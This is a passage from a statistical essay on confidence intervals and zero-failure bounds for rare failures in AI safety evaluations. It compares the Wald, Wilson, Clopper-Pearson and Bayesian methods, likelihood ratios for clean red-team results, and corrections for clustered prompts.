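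The Agresti-Coull interval applies the Wald formula after adding z²/2 (about two) imaginary failures and as many imaginary successes. With p̃ = (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), it is

p̃ ± z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + z²)).

When the test has only one real failure, the imaginary ones outnumber it, and the centre of the interval moves from 0.1% to 0.29%.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian credible interval. Its prior, Beta(½, ½), favours rates near 0 and 100%. After x failures in n trials, the posterior is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The posterior lies between the two distributions that give the Clopper-Pearson limits, so the Jeffreys interval is always inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

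| Interval | Limits for 1 failure in 1,000 | Symmetric around | Coverage if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.10% to 0.30% | the estimate | 63.2% |
| Agresti-Coull | −0.04% to 0.62% | 0.29% | 98.1% |
| Wilson | 0.018% to 0.56% | 0.29%, or the estimate on the log-odds scale | 92.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.011% to 0.47% | neither | 98.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0025% to 0.56% | neither | 98.1% |

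The log-odds scale is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which for rare failures is almost the same as the logarithm of the rate. On this scale the Wilson interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate. Its limits solve the quadratic equation

p²(1 + z²/n) − p(2p̂ + z²/n) + p̂² = 0,

so their product is p̂²/(1 + z²/n). The same calculation for the success rate gives (1 − p̂)²/(1 + z²/n). Dividing one by the other shows that the odds at the two limits multiply to the square of the estimated odds. In the example, the interval multiplies and divides the estimated odds by 5.67.

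### Coverage of the Wald and Wilson intervals

When the true failure rate is 0.1% and each test has 1,000 responses, the Wald interval contains the true rate in only 63% of tests. Of the tests where it misses, 99.8% are the ones with no failures, described earlier, and the rest have six or more failures.

A larger sample does not reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the Wald interval's coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, drops to 79.2% at 592, rises again to 94.8% at 953 and drops to 85.2% at 954. The first drop occurs because the upper limit after one failure in n trials is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% for 591 trials and just below it for 592. With 592 trials, the interval therefore misses the true rate whenever there is exactly one failure, which happens in about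 15% of tests.

The Wilson interval has smaller dips in coverage, caused by its lower limit. At a true rate of 0.1%, three failures in 1,000 responses give a lower limit of 0.102%, so the interval misses the true rate whenever there are three or more failures. The worst case is a true rate just below 0.0177%, the lower limit after one failure. The interval then contains the true rate only if there are no failures, so coverage is 83.8%. Brown and colleagues remove these dips by replacing the Wilson lower limit for the smallest counts with one from the Poisson distribution. After one failure, the new limit is 0.051/n, or 0.0051% for 1,000 responses.

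In these misses, the whole interval lies above the true rate. For rare failures, the Wilson upper limit is slightly higher than the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for any count up to about 20, so someone who needs only a cautious upper limit can safely use Wilson. However, a claim that a model fails at least 0.018% of the time is less certain than the stated confidence level suggests.

The Jeffreys interval has a less conservative upper limit than the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the true rate is just above 0.47%, a test of 1,000 responses has a 5.3% chance of finding at most one failure, in which case the whole Jeffreys interval lies below the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval lies below it in only 0.9% of tests.

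### Why exact intervals cover too often

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate in more than 95% of tests because failure counts are whole numbers. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and each test has 1,000 responses. The interval is allowed to exclude the true rate because of too many failures in at most 2.5% of tests. Three or more failures occur in 8.0% of tests and four or more in 1.9%, so the interval excludes the true rate only when there are at least four failures. It never excludes the true rate because of too few failures, since even a count of zero occurs in far more than 2.5% of tests, and the 2.5% allowed for low counts goes unused.

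*On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) points out that this second loss affects every sufficiently small rate. With 1,000 responses, the upper limit is lowest when there are no failures, at 0.37%. The interval therefore never lies entirely below a true rate under 0.37%, and its coverage for all such rates is at least 97.5%.

Randomisation could bring the coverage down to exactly 95%. After three failures, for example, the evaluator could exclude a failure rate of 0.1% from the interval with probability of about 10%. But two evaluators with identical data might then report different intervals, which few readers would accept.

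Another remedy is to drop the requirement of equal tails. In 1954 Theodore Sterne proposed a single two-sided test for each candidate rate, which accepts counts from most to least likely until their total probability reaches 95%. In 1956 Edwin Crow refined how to choose between sets of counts that are equally small. Helge Blaker's method, from 2000, computes the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed and the probability of a count at least as low. It takes the smaller of the two, adds the largest probability from the opposite tail that does not exceed it, and rejects the rate if the sum is 5% or less. All three methods guarantee at least 95% coverage.

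The two-sided methods and Clopper-Pearson treat a candidate failure rate of 0.004% differently. At this rate, 96.1% of tests with 1,000 responses find no failures and 3.9% find at least one. After one failure, the Clopper-Pearson interval still includes this rate, because 3.9% is more than the 2.5% allowed on that side. The two-sided methods exclude it, because they can use the whole 5% on that side.

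After 1 failure in 1,000, Blaker's interval runs from 0.0051% to 0.553%, compared with 0.0025% to 0.556% for Clopper-Pearson. The lower limit doubles, but the interval is only 1% shorter. Sterne's interval, from 0.0051% to 0.575%, is longer than Clopper-Pearson's, even though Agresti and Min credit his approach with the smallest total length over all possible counts. The average reduction in length is larger. For a test of ten trials, Agresti and Min found that the Blyth-Still interval, a later version of Sterne's, had an expected length 5% to 13% below Clopper-Pearson's, depending on the true rate.

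The main drawback of Blaker's interval is that it doesn't limit the error on each side to 2.5%. If the true rate is just below 0.0051%, the whole interval lies above it in 5% of tests, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely above the true rate in at most 2.5% of tests. An evaluator therefore can't present the upper end of a Blaker interval as a 97.5% upper bound.

The shorter intervals can also have odd properties. Sterne's method sometimes produces two separate ranges of rates. In the example, Blaker's upper limit is the same at 95% and 96% confidence. Thulin and Zwanzig (2017) show in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions* that, for several popular short intervals, lowering the confidence level does not always shorten the interval. Klaschka, who wrote the manual for the BlakerCI software, adds that Blaker's test and the interval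 derived from it can give conflicting results for a particular rate unless the user adjusts the test.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

Whether extra coverage is a fault depends on what "95%" means. Brown and colleagues take it to mean approximately 95%, sometimes slightly more and sometimes slightly less. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 trials. For larger samples, they consider Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull comparable and prefer Agresti-Coull because it is the simplest.

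Several statisticians who commented on the paper disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. They also questioned whether exact intervals have to be longer. In tests of 25 trials, two exact intervals that don't require equal tails were shorter on average than the Wilson interval when the true rate was below 10%.

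In reply, Brown and colleagues noted that these exact intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson at other rates, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the analysis cannot deliver a strict guarantee. Thomas Santner had proposed a compromise that lowers the nominal level of an exact interval until its average coverage is 95%. For 50 trials, the nominal level was 93.5%. Brown and colleagues thought this method was too complicated for what it gained.

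The argument about approximate models applies to AI evaluations, where judges mislabel responses and prompts are often related. But these problems can lower coverage further, so they are a weak reason to give up coverage in the calculation itself. Average coverage is also a poor guide to rare failures, because Brown and colleagues average over all rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% get only 1% of the weight, and the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals have their deepest dips in coverage at those rates. For the same reason, their dividing line of 40 trials doesn't suit rare failures. When one failure is expected in 1,000 responses, the count is very skewed, and the Agresti-Coull interval that they recommend for a test of this size has a negative lower limit. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull themselves prefer Wilson for practical work and their own interval for elementary teaching.

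In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2024) simulated 100,000 tests at each of several sample sizes, with a true rate of one in a million, and counted how often each nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

| Expected failures | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
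| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

When the Wald interval misses the true rate, it again usually errs in the dangerous direction, by understating the failure rate. With five expected failures, the interval lies below the true rate in 12.5% of tests and above it in only 0.5%.

Bai and Lam point out that using the Wald interval because the test has found, say, 30 failures is circular reasoning. It assumes that the observed count is close to the expected one, which is what the interval is supposed to establish.

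Bai and Lam also derived an interval from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count is far from its expected value. The interval's coverage is never below 95%, and unlike Clopper-Pearson it has a simple formula. But after 1 failure in 1,000 its upper limit is 0.93%, far above Clopper-Pearson's 0.56%, and its coverage in the simulations was over 99.5%. They therefore consider it useful only for theory. In practice, they recommend Clopper-Pearson when the stated coverage must be guaranteed and Wilson otherwise.

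This advice is sensible for safety evaluations too. After one failure, the two upper limits differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, so a decision about the worst plausible rate will rarely depend on which interval is used. The lower limits differ by a factor of seven, and a claim that a model fails at least a certain fraction of the time needs the exact lower limit.

### Precision relative to the rate

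A margin of 0.1 percentage points is precise for a rate of 10% and useless for a rate of 0.01%. For rare failures, the natural measure of precision is therefore the standard error as a share of the rate,

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the failure count. It is 50% with 4 failures, 20% with 25 and 10% with 100. Observing 25 failures in a thousand responses gives almost the same relative precision as observing 25 in a million, because more responses improve it only by producing more failures.

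McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, use this idea to plan and judge tests. Their relative margin of error is half the length of the interval divided by the rate, or about 1.96/√x for the Wald interval. They recommend aiming for a value between 0.1 and 0.5. Larger values make the interval too vague, and smaller ones usually require more data than they are worth. For a relative margin ε, the Wald formula requires

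n = z²(1 − p)/(ε²p)

trials. The table applies it to a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Relative margin | Responses needed | Expected failures | Wald coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 million | 15 | 93.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 million | 24 | 93.1% |
| 0.2 | 9.6 million | 96 | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 38 million | 384 | 95.0% |

The Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals need nearly the same numbers of responses. At a margin of 0.4, Clopper-Pearson needs 3.4 million, about 40% more than Wald.

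To use the formula, an evaluator must guess the failure rate before the test. Suppose an evaluator plans for a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a relative margin of 0.4, but the true rate is 1 in a million. The test will produce about 2.4 failures instead of 24, and the relative margin will be about 1.3.

McGrath and Burke argue that the choice of interval matters less than the literature suggests. The Wald interval performs worst in small samples, but in those samples none of the four intervals they compared achieves a relative margin of 0.5 or less. Once the sample is large enough, all four have similar coverage. Wilson still did best when they searched for the sample size beyond which coverage stays within one percentage point of 95% and the relative margin stays at or below 0.5. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, Wilson needs 2.9 million trials, Agresti-Coull 4.7 million, Wald 7.4 million and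 Clopper-Pearson 10 million. Clopper-Pearson needs so many because their standard counts coverage above 96% as an error, whereas Scholz welcomes the extra coverage as a precaution.

Their argument fits an evaluator who wants to estimate a rate, but not one who only needs to rule out high rates. One of their examples is a COVID-19 vaccine trial with 8 cases among 21,720 vaccinated people. The relative margin is 0.69, and they consider the interval too wide. But the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.073%, and a safety decision may require only that limit. The choice of interval still matters to such an evaluator, because if the true rate equalled the estimate, coverage would be only 89.2% for the Wald interval, compared with 95.2% for the Wilson interval.

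### The choice in language-model evaluations

Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, tested how reliably language models format text. They gave 4,179 prompts to each of nine models and checked whether code blocks in the responses began and ended correctly. Their scoring program reports a 95% Wilson interval with every failure rate.

In the main set of prompts, 38.0% of the complete responses had these failures, with suitable content but broken formatting. At that rate the choice of interval hardly matters, since with 180 responses the Wald and Wilson limits differ by about 0.3 percentage points. It matters for extreme results, such as when all 180 of a model's responses failed, as happened under some conditions. The Wilson interval then runs from 97.9% to 100%, whereas the Wald interval would have been the single point 100%.

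Other evaluations, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, report standard errors, which work well for averages over many responses. But when a rate is based on one failure, a reader who adds and subtracts two standard errors gets the Wald interval, whose upper limit is about half as high as it should be.

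## What a test with no failures shows

A system that sometimes fails can have a perfect record. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) gave three small language models a repeated task in which a software tool failed at random with a preset probability. At the three lowest settings, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, the tool never failed in any of 90 sets of trials, so its records looked the same as those of a tool that never fails. However, a test with no failures can still rule out high failure rates.

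### The rule of three

If a model fails independently with probability p on each response, the chance of n responses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test of n independent trials has no failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would produce no failures in fewer than 5% of such tests. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

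James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in medicine to 1975. The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound. For 20 trials, it gives 15% rather than 13.9%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that surgeons who recommended a technique based on one such series were premature or even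 irresponsible.

If the true failure rate equaled the upper bound, a second test of the same size would contain three failures on average. Observing no failures instead of one lowers the bound by only about a third. With 1,000 responses, the one-sided bound is 0.30% after no failures and 0.47% after one.

The rule can also set the size of a test. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing how reliably AI agents operate computer networks, uses it to calculate that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs without damage. The exact minimum is 299. But a 299-run test can show this only if no run causes damage, and an agent with a true damage rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of that. Allowing one failure raises the minimum to 473 runs.

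A verdict of safety is hard to interpret without the upper bound on the failure rate. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an automated evaluation procedure was tested on 20 components that contained no real signal, and it wrongly admitted none of them. The upper bound on the rate of wrong admissions was 13.9%, below a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance, so the verdict was "safety confirmed". Under that tolerance, 14 trials with no wrong admissions would have been enough.

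### Why some reports write 3.7/n

When a test has no failures, the lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is zero, but most software still allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. The upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. GraphPad tells users of its statistics program, in *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, that such an interval has 97.5% confidence. Bland uses the same convention in *Detecting a single event*, so his limit for 1,000 cases without a failure is 0.37%, rather than the 0.30% that a 5% chance of error would give.

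| Responses, none a failure | One-sided 95% bound (about 3/n) | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval (about 3.7/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.62% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.707% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0369% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000300% | 0.000369% |

If a test of n cases has no failures, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is about −ln(α)/n, where α is the permitted error, so 90% confidence gives 2.3/n. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses that level and reports an upper bound of 2.3% for 0 unsafe cases in 100. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

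Authors sometimes mislabel the 3/n bound. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* describes it as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, but it is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. The upper end of the 95% interval is 3.7/n, which is only 23% larger, so the error rarely matters for a single test. But when a reader compares two reports, a model can appear safer only because its developer used 3 instead of 3.7.

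The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the number of failures. Suppose they test 1,000 responses and report a two-sided 95% interval if there are failures but the one-sided 95% bound if there are none. When the true rate is 0.3%, the reported range falls below it in the 5% of tests with no failures and above it in the 1.2% with eight or more, so coverage is about 94%.

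### Bayesian bounds after a clean result

With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the 95% Bayesian upper bound after n clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or about 3/n. This equals the one-sided 95% confidence bound for n + 1 clean trials. The Jeffreys prior gives a bound of about 1.9/n. For 520 clean responses, the bound is 0.57% with the flat prior and 0.37% with the Jeffreys prior.

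The Jeffreys figure is lower because that prior puts more probability close to zero, and a test with no failures gives no evidence against rates that low. If the true rate is just above 0.37%, a test of 520 responses has no failures 15% of the time, so evaluators who used the Jeffreys figure as a 95% confidence bound could be wrong three times as often as they claimed.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that other priors in the same symmetric family can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. After a test with no failures, the choice among these priors, which statisticians call "noninformative", can therefore determine the bound. Winkler and colleagues also find them unrealistic, since each gives a 50% probability to failure rates above one half.

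Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on actual knowledge, and their example shows how much the prior can affect the upper bound. A new contrast agent for medical imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.75%. With the data from the 167 patients, their 95% upper bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

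Most of this reduction comes from the prior. Before any patient received the new agent, the prior gave an 88% probability to a risk below 0.11%, and the 167 clean cases raised that only to 95%. Without the prior, reaching the same bound would take about 2,700 patients without a reaction. Such a prior may be reasonable for a drug that closely resembles its predecessor. An AI developer who bases a prior on an earlier model's failure rate assumes that the new model behaves similarly, which is often what the test was supposed to check.

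A prior can even turn a clean result into near certainty that a system never fails. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) discusses another prior proposed by Harold Jeffreys, which puts extra probability on failure rates of exactly 0% and 100%. If each of these gets 25% and the other 50% is spread evenly over the rates in between, the probability that the system never fails is (n + 1)/(n + 3) after n clean trials. After 520 clean trials it is 99.6%, although a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass the same test 59% of the time. With a flat prior over all rates, the probability that the system never fails is zero after any number of clean trials.

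Winkler and colleagues also raise a good objection to upper bounds. People often use the bound as a cautious estimate in a further calculation, where it may not be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the false-positive rate is set at its upper bound, 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder is below 2%. With the average rate given their prior and the data, 1 in 14,000, the chance is 5.3%. An evaluator who uses the upper bound on a judge's false-alarm rate could likewise underestimate the chance that the first flagged response is a real failure.

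### Clean results on tasks with several steps

The flat prior and the confidence bound agree for a single rate, but they can differ widely when an evaluator multiplies several rates. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested whether two Gemini models could complete a four-step task that might help an AI system spread on its own. They ran each model ten times at each step, starting from a prepared position, and no run succeeded. With a flat prior for every step, they reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one try.

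In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed the same record with confidence bounds. The worst case they could not rule out was an 8.8% chance of success at each step, or about 1 in 16,600 for the whole task. The flat-prior bound is about six times higher. They do not make this comparison, because a Bayesian bound does not limit how often a procedure errs at each possible true rate.

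Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that can keep trying. The forty clean runs are enough to bound the chance of completion below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual steps if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already passed. Both figures also assume that an agent that reaches a step by itself is no more likely to pass it than one placed there by the evaluator. The test does not check this assumption, and the paper cites earlier work in which estimates from prepared steps were too low.

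### Kaur's likelihood ratios

Developers often want to claim more than an upper bound, for example that a new model fails half as often as the old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result supports such a claim. (Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs.)

Kaur compares two possible failure rates, a higher rate p and a lower rate rp, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower rate. For a clean result it is

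[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio near 1 therefore changes almost nothing.

Kaur's main example compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used safety benchmark AdvBench. The chance of seeing no failures is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after seeing no failures.

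For small failure rates p and rp, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials at rate p, divided by the same probability at rate rp, is about e^(−np(1 − r)). With n and r fixed, this ratio approaches 1 as p falls, so a test with no failures does little to distinguish the two rates when almost no failures are expected at either.

The chance of exactly one failure is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), so the likelihood ratio is 1/r times the ratio for n − 1 clean responses. In the main example, this ratio is 1.54. As the rates fall, it approaches 1/r, which is 2 here because the higher rate is twice the lower. The table gives Kaur's results for 520 prompts as likelihood ratios. Values below 1 favour the lower rate, and values above 1 favour the higher.

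| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after no failures | Likelihood ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

The two results carry equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when p is about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For 520 prompts and r = ½, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.133%. The clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.41, and one failure multiplies them by 1.41. Below 0.133%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and above it the reverse is true. With r = ½, the two are always equally strong when the expected number of failures at the higher rate is 0.69, so in a test with ten times as many prompts this happens at a rate ten times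 lower.

Above the crossing, a clean result outweighs a failure, which Kaur presents as good news for benchmarks, but over most of that range both results favour the lower rate. Above 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate because the higher rate would produce more than one on average. At 1% against 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds on the higher rate by 14, and a single failure divides them by 7. A failure favours the higher rate but is outweighed by a clean result only between 0.133% and 0.27%.

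The same formula gives the number of prompts a developer needs. The table compares this number with the number needed to meet a simpler requirement, that a model with the higher rate should have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures.

| Higher rate p | Clean result has at most a 5% chance at p | Clean result halves the odds of p against p/2 | Clean result divides those odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
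| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

How strong the evidence from a test with no failures needs to be depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, the result must divide the odds that it is unsafe by 100. When the safe failure rate is half the unsafe one, this takes 915 prompts without a failure for an unsafe rate of 1%, and 92,097 for an unsafe rate of 0.01%.

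Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the most a developer can afford, and concludes that no feasible benchmark can halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. A larger budget would lower this limit. Angell and colleagues, for example, drew over three million responses from each model, although these were repeated answers to 313 requests and so not three million independent trials. A stricter judge can also bring the failure rate above the limit by counting milder failures, but the result then concerns those failures, and linking them to catastrophic ones takes a further argument.

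### How the bound and the weak evidence fit together

The ratio of 0.77 is for a failure rate of 0.1% against 0.05%. The same 520 clean responses give a ratio of 0.096 for 0.5% against 0.05%, and 0.007 for 1% against 0.05%. They are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1%, but they hardly distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. Reducing the lower rate further doesn't help much, since even against a model that never fails, a rate of 0.1% has a ratio of 0.59.

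That last comparison connects Kaur's ratios to the upper bound. A model that never fails is certain to produce a clean result, so the likelihood ratio of any failure rate p against a rate of zero is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this ratio falls to 0.05. For 520 responses the bound is 0.57%, well above both 0.1% and 0.05%. A developer can therefore correctly report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57% and still have almost no evidence that it fell from 0.1% to 0.05%.

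Kaur's term "false certification" for the chance of a clean result at a given failure rate can mislead, because whether a pass is false depends on what the developer claimed. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of getting through 520 prompts with no failures. That pass would be a false certificate if the developer claimed a rate below 0.1%, but not if the developer claimed a rate below 0.57%. The share of passing models that have a 0.1% failure rate is a different figure, which depends on how common such models are.

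Showing an improvement directly takes far more data than bounding one model's failure rate. According to Kaur, a developer who has reduced the rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%.

More effective attacks can reduce the number of trials needed, but only if they separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur's hypothetical attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 9. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five independent failed campaigns would divide the odds by only 7.6. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers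 adapt each prompt to the previous answers.

This calculation requires the campaign's success rate against a model that certainly has the dangerous capability, which Kaur finds laboratories almost never report. It also requires the success rate against acceptable models, which is harder to measure. Evaluators need neither rate if they have reproduced a failure and only want to know whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. When false alarms are rare, a reproduced failure answers that question almost conclusively, whereas a test with no failures leaves the answer almost as uncertain as before.

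## Dependent prompts, labelling errors and early stopping

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent, that the judge labels them correctly, that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance, and that the prompts come from the population of interest. If any of these assumptions fails, a correctly computed interval can miss the true rate far more often than its nominal confidence level implies.

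### Prompts that fail together

Many test sets contain groups of similar prompts, such as 25 rewordings of one template. If one prompt in a group makes the model fail, the others are more likely to as well, so each adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

Let m be the number of prompts in a group and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same group. If each outcome has variance σ², the group's total has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Independent prompts would give only mσ². The ratio of the two,

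1 + (m − 1)ρ,

is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. In an example from Kaur, a test has 25 prompts per template and ρ is 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4. The average over 1,000 such prompts is only as precise as one over 294 independent prompts, and its standard error is 1.84 times what the usual formula gives.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test, and by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. On MGSM, which repeats each maths question in about ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.28 within groups. Miller also warns against treating several answers to one question as independent trials, and recommends averaging them before computing the standard error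 across questions.

Miller's formula is cluster-robust, meaning that it estimates the variance from the group totals without modelling the correlation. When failures are rare, those totals contain almost no information about the correlation. Suppose 1,000 prompts from 40 templates produce two failures. The cluster-robust standard error is 1.40 times the ordinary one if both failures come from the same template, and 0.98 times if they come from different templates. The correction therefore depends entirely on whether the two failures happen to share a template. After a single failure, the formula always gives slightly less than the ordinary standard error.

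A beta-binomial interval treats each template's failure rate as a draw from a beta distribution, and the evaluator tests candidate values of the average rate as before. With fewer than two failures, the evaluator cannot tell from the data whether failures cluster within templates. The evaluator therefore has to assume a value for ρ, the correlation between outcomes on prompts from the same template, and the interval depends heavily on that value.

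| Assumption about 40 templates with 25 prompts each | One-sided 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 0.30% |
| ρ = 0.1, template rates follow a beta distribution | 0.61% |
| ρ = 0.1, most templates never fail and the rest fail about 11% of the time | 0.82% |
| Binomial bound with the effective sample size of 294 | 1.01% |
| Prompts from one template all fail or all succeed | 7.2% |

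The second and third rows have the same correlation but different bounds, so knowing ρ is not enough to determine the bound. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because it is not a count of independent trials. Survey statisticians often do so anyway, and in this example the resulting bound is conservative.

Earlier results can supply the missing correlation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared tests of 100 maths problems. When the problems came from 10 templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The ordinary intervals stayed the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself raised coverage only to 85%. On a coding benchmark whose 40 tasks all came from one software project, the same method had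 0% coverage because there was only one group to resample.

Qiu then estimated ρ from separate questions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. This correction did not work for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%. Safety tests may have the same problem, since the chance of at least one failure in many attempts has the same form.

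Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against normal approximations in tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals for 100 independent questions covered the true value 92.5% of the time. With grouped questions, Miller's adjustment also gave too little coverage in small tests, and only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. That comparison favours the Bayesian model, because the simulation drew the true values from the model's own prior. The prior also spread success rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so the simulations are weak evidence about rare failures. A few hundred questions is not a safe threshold when failures are rare, because the skewness depends on the expected number of failures rather than the number of questions.

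### The rate per prompt and the rate per response

Grouping also affects what a reported rate means. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than responses. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

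Users see individual responses, however, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. As in the AIRBench runs described earlier, sampling more responses to each prompt would raise the rate per prompt but leave the rate per response about the same.

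Dividing 4 by 1,640 mixes prompts with responses. The resulting interval is 0.07% to 0.62%, and its upper limit is one fifth of the correct upper limit for prompts. The calculation also treats responses to the same prompt as independent, although according to the card, about half of the responses to one prompt went wrong.

### Judges that mislabel responses

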